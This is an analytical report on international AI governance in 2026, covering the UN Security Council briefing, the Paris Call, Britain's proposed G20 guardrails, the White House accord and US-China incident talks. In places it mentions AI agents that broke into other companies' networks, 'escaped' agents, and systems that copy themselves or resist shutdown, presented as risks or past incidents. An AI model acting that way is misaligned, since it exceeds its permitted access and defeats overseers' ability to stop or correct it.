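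Amodei made the most specific proposals. He suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and evaluation methods that keep up with the models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents. He said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but that no company could manage the risks alone.

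A treaty already covers part of the ban he proposed. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop or produce biological weapons by any means, which includes using AI. A new agreement would add to this mainly if it specified what governments should require of developers, for example that models refuse to help users make dangerous viruses and that outside experts test whether they refuse.

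Altman asked for cooperation in more general terms. He said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic processes and accountable governments should shape them, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China and Russia, both members of the Council, would be unlikely to accept democratic control.

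Delangue wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but unlike the others, he thought the greatest risk was unequal access to powerful AI. Attackers might have better tools than the people defending against them, and a handful of companies or countries might have systems that nobody else could use. His remedy was open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He said Hugging Face had defended itself during the summer's attack with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

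That experience is a serious argument against safety rules that hinder defenders more than attackers. It does not settle the case for open models, because attackers can download them too and developers cannot recall them once they are released. Delangue also has a commercial interest, because Hugging Face's business is built around sharing models. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, also supported open-source models, urging countries to promote them and warning against "digital hegemony", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Fu also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation.

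Britain and France supported international rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right to tell governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He wanted one set of global standards and promised to pursue it through the G20. France's Barrot compared AI with nuclear technology in its early days, which governments had to regulate to use well. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, said hesitation now must not lead to catastrophe later.

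The United States opposed any global regulatory scheme and had voted against the Panel. Its representative, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and wanted the UN to share best practices that help countries build their own expertise. But few governments can study a frontier model without outside help, so his argument also supports having a body like the Panel.

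RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting produced neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the pace of AI development. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* analyses an earlier Council statement, which stressed that AI use must comply with international law. Such statements need the consent of all fifteen members. In September, only three of them (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) had signed the call that Finland and Norway launched two days earlier.

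### What the UN can make binding

Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to states, apart from decisions on internal matters such as the UN's budget. A resolution that AI must stay under human control would therefore create no new legal duty for any government or company. The Assembly can still start treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked agreement at the negotiating conference. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

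The Security Council's decisions bind every UN member. They need nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so France could hold a debate on AI without US approval. It would apply to a resolution that set up inspections of data centres or limited the training of new models. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can therefore each block any binding Council decision about their own companies.

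The Council could still adopt a narrower measure despite the veto. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups. All five permanent members feared such groups, and none expected the resolution to limit its own arsenal. Amodei's proposal on biological weapons could take the same form, requiring every state to make its AI developers prevent their systems from helping people make such weapons. American officials might still object to the testing rules it would need. A limit on the pace of AI development would be much less likely to pass, because it would directly restrict the companies that Washington and Beijing want to see win.

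### The deadline for AI red lines

In September 2025, a year before these meetings, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the UN. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations had signed by the launch, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, ten Nobel laureates and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Some employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, but the companies themselves did not sign.

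The call left the choice of prohibitions to governments, but its organisers, three research and policy groups, gave examples. Some would restrict uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and scoring citizens on their behaviour. Others would restrict the development of systems that can copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. Rules on use are easier to write, because lawyers can describe the forbidden act. To enforce a rule against self-copying, inspectors would need a test that shows whether a model can copy itself before it does so.

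With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement. The closest measures are partial. The EU has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025, but only in its own market. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement has no legal force and there is no way to verify compliance. No treaty prohibits developers from building a model that can copy itself or resist being shut down.

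Governments could have started on the red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, the Geneva Dialogue in July or the Security Council in September. The signatories had asked for a great deal in fifteen months, since even the landmine treaty took more than two years to enter into force after Canada set a deadline for it. But governments could have shown progress without finishing a treaty, by agreeing on a single prohibition or opening negotiations on one. On 30 November 2026 Burnham was still asking them to accept the principle that humans must keep control.

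## The Paris Call and Britain's proposed G20 compact

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France persuaded governments and AI companies to sign the same declaration on frontier AI, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Three weeks later, Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, which he wants the G20 to adopt in November 2027. Neither leader is waiting for a treaty. A political declaration needs no ratification, so governments can finish one in months, and companies can sign it too.

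### Who joined the Paris Call

About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. It followed talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

The leaders of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives this list, which comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, and adds four non-profit organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Some reports mentioned seven companies, which is the number whose executives attended the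 meeting.

Only a few of the ten signatories develop frontier AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic do, but Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators and Synthesia for videos with artificial presenters. Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Neither did the United States or China, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

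Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part without signing, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan as a supporter. So Synthesia of London and Sakana AI of Tokyo made promises that their own governments did not. Five of the six governments had already signed the call led by Finland and Norway, and France had reportedly joined it since, so Macron mainly added companies to that group rather than states.

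The French presidency called the declaration the first to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates its novelty, because sixteen companies had already made safety promises at Seoul in 2024, and the preamble to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites them. The Paris Call's more novel feature is that it gives governments and companies separate duties in one document.

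### What the signatories promised

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Evaluators will look mainly at loss of control and at misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public register. Each developer now chooses its own tests and way of reporting them, so outsiders struggle to compare two models. With a working register, an official in Nairobi, for example, could look up how both models did on the same test.

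The exception for sensitive results could leave much of the register blank. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a virus would be useful to a terrorist, so evaluators have good reason to withhold it. But companies also have commercial reasons to call a result sensitive, and readers cannot tell from a blank entry which reason applied. The register may therefore have the least detail on the abilities that most worry governments.

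Developers, for their part, promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, help qualified independent experts to evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and set up mechanisms to interrupt a model's operation. A company that runs a model on its own servers can interrupt it by cutting off access, but cannot do so for copies that users have downloaded. Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Cohere have all released downloadable models, so the last promise can cover only the copies they run themselves, unless they stop publishing such models.

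Governments and companies also agreed to improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated international mechanism for cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of reprisal. These could matter more than the public register, because employees often know about a problem long before an outside evaluator does.

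Policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. ABC Color reports that they aim to protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict. A government could keep the promise by making developers pay for all the damage their escaped agents cause, which would protect victims, or by setting a low cap on damages, which would give companies certainty at the victims' expense.

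Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted countries to exchange more information on risk assessment and mentioned the expertise of Japan's own AI safety institute. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). Such states could still use the same tests. For example, two countries could measure a model's hacking ability in the same way, and then one could ban its release while the other published advice. Even with common tests, however, a company would have a reason to release the model first in the more lenient country, and users elsewhere might reach it over the internet.

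### The criticism that the Call lacks teeth

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said that the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. A company could therefore test a model, find that it gives real help to people building biological weapons, publish as much of the result as is safe, inform governments and release the model anyway, without breaking its promises on evaluation and disclosure.

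Libnanews reported that the Élysée's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards for the AI industry had not worked before.

Macron's supporters could answer that setting limits on AI depends on measuring its risks. Governments still lack the common thresholds for severe risk that the Seoul ministers wanted, partly because developers and institutes test models in different ways. A shared evaluation method is a sensible step towards limits. A binding text would also have taken longer and might have lost the support of some of the companies.

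Voluntary promises can also acquire some legal force. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and a public safety promise could be evidence in such a case. The promise has to be specific enough to prove that the company broke it.

These are good reasons to start with a modest text, but they do not explain why it has no dates. The signatories could have promised to open the register by June 2027 without agreeing on any risk limits. CeSIA's objection is stronger as a complaint about missing deadlines, which the signatories could easily have set, than as a complaint that Macron failed to produce a treaty in one afternoon.

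### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham joined the Paris meeting by video and used it to promote Britain's G20 presidency. At the UN in September, he had presented Britain as an honest broker and promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He recalled that during the first industrial revolution, in the north of England, life became worse for workers long before it improved.

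Burnham's argument had become more urgent by 30 November, because a cyberattack the week before had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. He told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not identified the attackers. He then read from the AI Security Institute's letter.

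The institute gave as its main warning that AI could outrun people's ability to control it, but was "highly uncertain" even that this could happen. The Associated Press report on WSOC-TV made the institute sound a good deal more confident, saying it believed this "though is not certain".

The institute was firmer about current safety techniques, which it said have "significant limitations", as quoted in Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. There is no reliable evidence that these techniques will work on much more capable systems, though that does not show they will fail. Aviation regulators expect a manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe before they let it carry passengers. Burnham did not propose to put the same burden of proof on AI developers.

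The letter's origin is a reason to use it with some care. According to Politico's account, which Enikos summarised, Burnham asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for the hearing. The resulting letter is a list of worries, whereas a full assessment would also include reasons they may not come true. Still, the institute was candid about its doubts, even though the prime minister wanted the document as a warning.

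### The four guardrails

Burnham's guardrails, as the Prime Minister's Office set them out, are these:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about what they know of the risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors.

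The guardrail on control is the most important and the hardest to meet. Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, but companies already let AI systems write code that no person reads closely. He could mean that a human must approve each step, which no leading company ensures today, or only that a human must be able to stop the work. All of them may meet the second standard, even a company whose staff no longer understand the work.

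Rules on disclosure and independent checks are easier to write because a regulator can record whether a company reported an incident within a set time and whether it let inspectors in. Public confidence in AI as a force for good is more an aim for governments than a duty for anyone, and advertising could raise it while the models became more dangerous.

Burnham also says that elected governments must shape AI's future, but none of the guardrails includes this. The omission helps his diplomacy, because the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, which hold no competitive national elections. His argument about democracy is aimed at British voters and the companies.

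His team prepared the guardrails in haste over the weekend before the hearing, according to Enikos. That Saturday Burnham also phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The domestic measures his office listed included tougher cybersecurity rules, a new cabinet committee and £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services. They did not include a law requiring frontier developers to follow the guardrails.

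### How the G20 decides

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or voting rules. The presidency passes to a different country each year, and that country's officials draft a declaration with the other leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas. By custom they work by consensus, so a member that objects to a sentence can usually have it removed. The declaration is political, so it creates no legal duties for members.

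The Johannesburg summit in November 2025 showed the limits of the consensus custom. According to *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025), the United States boycotted the meeting, and the other leaders adopted a declaration drafted without it. Argentina left the talks just before the envoys approved the text. The White House accused South Africa of misusing its presidency to push the declaration through over American objections.

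Burnham could do the same in Manchester, but he would gain little. South Africa wanted a declaration on climate change and other global problems, which the remaining members could act on by themselves. A compact on frontier AI without the United States would leave out the government with the most authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

G20 leaders have often agreed on AI before. In 2019 they endorsed non-binding principles drawn from those of the OECD. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that the passages on governing AI never mention competition, race or rivalry. He takes this as a sign that cooperation on AI can survive other conflicts. It is better evidence that diplomats will write cooperative language when it requires nothing of their governments. After the United States began restricting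 exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, both countries continued to endorse such language at the G20.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups drew up principles that each country then put into practice. His Labour predecessor Gordon Brown chaired the April 2009 London summit, where leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation. Separately, a committee of banking supervisors in Basel set higher standards for the capital banks must hold against losses.

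The Basel standards are not legally binding, but governments wrote them into national law and the Basel Committee published assessments of how well they had done so. In 2014 it graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant". Nobody could fine the EU, but the standards were precise enough for outsiders to show where its law fell short. Burnham could reasonably aim for AI standards that work the same way.

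He starts from a weaker position than Brown. In Brown's case, the banks had already failed, governments had already spent vast sums rescuing them, and every large economy already had supervisors with legal power to examine a bank's books. Most governments have no comparable power over an AI laboratory. WSOC-TV reported that the American counterpart of the AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

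### From Miami to Manchester

Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from President Trump in Miami later in December. Before then, the institute is to publish details of international technical standards for discussion. Britain has been preparing for this with Canada. In October the two governments agreed to develop compatible AI security standards, share sensitive information and explore joint evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Andrew Strait, who led the institute's work on societal resilience until August, doubts that Britain will have fully developed standards soon, because they take years to write.

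The Miami summit is unlikely to settle anything about AI. Enikos reports that no separate session on technology is expected and that the war in Ukraine will probably dominate, since Trump has invited Russia. British officials plan to bring up the guardrails in private. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, expects little more than a speech by Burnham, followed by detailed talks in 2027. Officials usually settle the outline of a summit agreement in meetings up to March.

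The leaders then meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This schedule is normal for the G20, but Burnham himself has warned that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

Some British officials therefore favour a two-stage approach. Governments would begin with standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, many of which are already under discussion. A formal global agreement on regulation would follow, though the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. The plan is realistic about the United States, since Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, but its first stage would rely on the self-supervision that Burnham's call for independent checks is meant to replace.

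Parliamentarians have also criticised the plan. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who chairs the cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles need a great deal more work. A Labour MP told Politico anonymously that the British approach was a mess and that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20. This criticism is fair, because officials have yet to write the plan's details. Vagueness can be useful at the start of a negotiation because it gives governments nothing specific to reject, but it also prevents them from preparing concessions.

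Burnham might find support in India. At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI with effective human oversight, audits of systems that affect people's lives or security, and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Leaders or ministers from five other G20 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) were among the first signatories of the call led by Finland and Norway.

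Among company leaders, Amodei has gone further than Burnham on the pace of frontier development, proposing legislation in a November essay that would include measures to manage it, along with risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. The guardrails do not mention pace, although the speed of development is the main concern in the institute's letter.

### King Charles's principles

On 4 December, four days after the hearing, King Charles III presented ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with Burnham and Hassabis among the guests. The King had worked on them with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others since a meeting at his Scottish residence in September. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and "prudence at the frontier"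 as common sense. They also call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design, for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences.

The Ditchley Foundation, which helped run the discussions, said the principles are not intended to prescribe a regulatory system. The King had little choice, because a British monarch stays out of political disputes and could not campaign for a law that Parliament might reject. Hassabis praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values. Others may find that message convenient for the industry. Google did not sign the Paris Call, which includes promises on outside testing and interruption, but its AI laboratory helped write these principles, which create no such duties.

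### What a signatory could be shown to have broken

The three texts differ most clearly when applied to specific things a company might do. The table assumes that the company has endorsed all three and that the G20 has adopted the guardrails in Burnham's current wording.

| Conduct | Paris Call | Four guardrails | King Charles's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses to let any independent expert test its model | Clear breach | Clear breach | Arguable, under transparency |
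| It keeps quiet for two months after its model breaks into another company's network | Arguable, because the promise is to strengthen reporting | Probable breach of the duty to report quickly | Arguable, under honesty |
| It publishes alarming test results and releases the model anyway | No clear breach | Breach only if people cannot control the model | Arguable, under prudence |

The Paris Call is already in effect, so its signatories can now break any specific promises they made in it. If OpenAI turned away every qualified evaluator, for example, a journalist could compare its conduct with what it signed. The signatories set no deadline for opening the public register, so if it were still empty in 2028, they would look slow but would not clearly have broken a promise.

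The guardrails are still a proposal, and even after Manchester they might bind the wrong party. G20 members are governments, but the guardrails mostly cover what developers do. If an American company hid an incident, the United States could say that it had supported the principle and the company had ignored it. To close this gap, members would have to promise to impose the duties in their own law, as they did with the Basel standards. Trump's administration would resist that promise more than any of the four guardrails.

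Outsiders could almost never show that a company had broken the King's principles. For example, two companies could make opposite choices about a risky release and each call its own decision prudent.

A little more detail would change several of these answers. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the institute's standards set a similar deadline for AI incidents, nobody would need to interpret "quick", and a company that stayed silent for two months would be 59 days late.

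## The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call or the call led by Finland and Norway, and the Manchester Compact would achieve little without these two countries. The American government opposes global rules on AI but has begun to deal with China directly. The Chinese government supports global rules that leave each state in charge of its own developers.

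In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. On 20 November Trump said that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. Two months earlier he had written that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

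### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, although the United States signed the declaration there. Trump continued the same policy when he attacked a "globalist scheme" at the UN this September. American officials object much more to international bodies with authority over AI than to nonbinding declarations.

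*America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) set out the White House's reasons at greater length. The plan argued that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called for American companies to export whole packages of chips, models and software, so that friendly countries would depend on American technology instead of China's.

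People who favour American leadership over a treaty assume that advanced AI will bring great military and economic power to whoever has the best of it. They argue that a treaty would restrain the two leading countries unequally. If an American company broke the rules, its employees, reporters or a court might expose it. A Chinese company could break them with its government's help, and outsiders might never find out. The United States could then lose its lead to a one-party state by keeping its word. On this view, free countries are safer if the United States stays ahead. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument on 20 November, when he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

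This is a strong objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, but a weaker one if inspectors can check compliance. It also leaves out the danger that a leading company may fail to control its own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer were American, and a larger American lead would not have stopped them. Relying on that lead would require other democracies to depend for their protection on a government they did not elect. Danish voters, for example, have no say over how an American president uses the most powerful AI systems.

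Trump's remark about a strong president has a serious point behind it, since an elected president can act within hours, while a treaty body might spend weeks arranging a meeting. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reported that before the September summit Trump opposed new rules that could slow AI but said American authorities could step in when necessary. But a president can stop a dangerous experiment only if somebody tells him about it, and other countries cannot rely on the judgement of a person whose term ends in January 2029.

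Trump has also proposed international action. At the UN in September 2025, he promised to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The convention has never had inspectors, so this would be a considerable change. He seems more willing to accept international arrangements that the United States designs and leads.

### The White House accord

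On 29 September 2026, a week after rejecting global rules at the UN, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his preferred name for AI in general. Six executives signed with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the one-page text is voluntary. It mainly sets out four layers of control inside and around each company.

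In the innermost layer, which is technical, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, particularly for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They are also to ensure that models do not break into computer systems unintentionally. Monitoring during training would begin earlier than the pre-release testing that Finland, Norway and their partners asked for.

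Each company then gives an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to have faults repaired. An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls again. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not set up a common auditor or choose a single testing method, so a company can pick an evaluator whose methods suit it. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but AI evaluators have no system like the one that oversees those auditors. Financial auditors need a licence and follow common standards, and a regulator inspects the work of those who audit listed American companies.

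The last layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and makes sure managers act on them. Its independence depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, for example, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows these measures to become law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its results, tell the government about an incident, stop at a given level of risk or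 develop its models more slowly.

The accord has more support among leading American developers than the Paris Call does. Google, Meta and xAI signed it but did not join the Paris Call six weeks later. Microsoft joined the Paris Call but did not sign the accord, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting. The accord probably appeals to companies partly because they can keep all the findings to themselves, whereas the Paris signatories promised a public register.

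Trump said he was considering a committee of about ten people to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026). Clayton is well placed to learn what foreign laboratories are doing. He has fewer ways to find out what American companies are doing, because the four layers give no government official a right to inspect them.

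### China's case for global rules

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China calls for AI to stay under human control, for testing based on a system's level of risk, and for an international institution within the UN to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai.

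China bases its case mainly on development, arguing in the initiative that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which it mainly means American limits on chip exports. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and many suspect that rich countries will write safety rules that protect their own companies' lead. When a rival refuses to sell a country advanced chips, that country has reason to ask whether the rival is worried about safety or competition.

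The Chinese government can also cite its domestic rules. A company must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and in 2024 a state standards committee listed loss of control over AI among the risks that developers should prepare for. The American federal government has no equivalent licence for chatbots. But the Chinese assessment also serves censorship, because regulations in force since 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

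The Chinese proposals are weakest as a means of control in their treatment of sovereignty. In its initiative, China asks AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. A poor country could use this principle to protect its citizens from a foreign company, but a powerful state could also use it to keep inspectors out of its own data centres. China has not proposed any limit on its own frontier developers that foreigners could check, and it declined to sign the Seoul thresholds.

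China prefers the UN partly on principle, because nearly every country is a member, and partly for the votes, because it often acts with the G77 and holds a veto in the Security Council. An organisation based in Shanghai would add to China's influence. American officials therefore have reason to be suspicious, but by refusing to take part, they leave China with fewer competitors in writing the rules.

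The two governments have supported each other's UN resolutions on AI before. China backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2024, and the United States backed a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills, adopted that July. Neither resolution is binding, but together they covered much of what the two governments now treat as rival agendas.

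### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without a joint result. On 16 November that year, Xi and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. China had not joined a similar commitment that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022.

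The sentence covers the final decision but not the information behind it. If an AI system misread satellite data and reported incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to respond would still decide in person, but on the basis of a machine's mistake. The American government's own policy was broader. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the government promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision.

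Biden and Xi gave up little by agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a computer. Their statement is therefore weak evidence that the two countries could agree on something that required major concessions. It does show that they can apply the general phrase "human control" to one specific decision, and it gave later negotiators wording to build on.

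### Two accounts of the September agreement

Talks on AI resumed alongside talks on trade when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Arab48 reported that, before the leaders met, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about AI agents running out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Both governments face these risks and can discuss them without accusing each other.

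At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete over AI but "may cooperate even more", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also said that AI must stay under human control. The governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed on. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both lists, and the passage from the Chinese list also appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

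| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's name and timing for the dialogue. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technologies "super intelligence," according to *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026). The Chinese list does not include this agreement and uses only the term "AI."

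The difference between "AI" and "SI" may come only from vanity and translation, but it could affect the scope of the agreement. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" (SI) for systems that do not exist yet. On 29 September Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of SI within 60 days, Business Standard reported. If they chose a narrow one, Chinese officials could treat a cyberattack with an ordinary model as an AI incident while American officials did not consider it an SI incident. The two governments could avoid this by listing the kinds of event that require a warning.

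### What the incident channel would need

The September texts include no starting date for the channel, no list of incidents that would justify using it and no description of what each side would disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. The governments also did not name the agencies that would run it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described the steps needed to set up such a channel in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the work. He thought one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

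China is further along on the first step, because operators of its most important networks must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but the White House accord adds no federal duty to report them. An American official might therefore learn of an escaped agent from the news and have no information to send to Beijing until then.

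Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents are either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. It is easier to imagine one government warning the other about an accident. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital by mistake, a quick call could stop Chinese officials from treating it as an attack by the American state. A government that had ordered such an attack would be unlikely to report it, and might use the channel to claim it was an accident. Triolo said the channel's survival would also depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

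The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in September 1971, each promising to notify the other immediately of an accident or other unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. But a channel is useful only if the other side answers, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. China and the United States also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible, which suggests that both see the problem.

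### The November meeting in Shenzhen

According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such an exchange would extend the talks beyond emergencies and, like the shared tests in the Paris Call, could prepare the way for a capability threshold.

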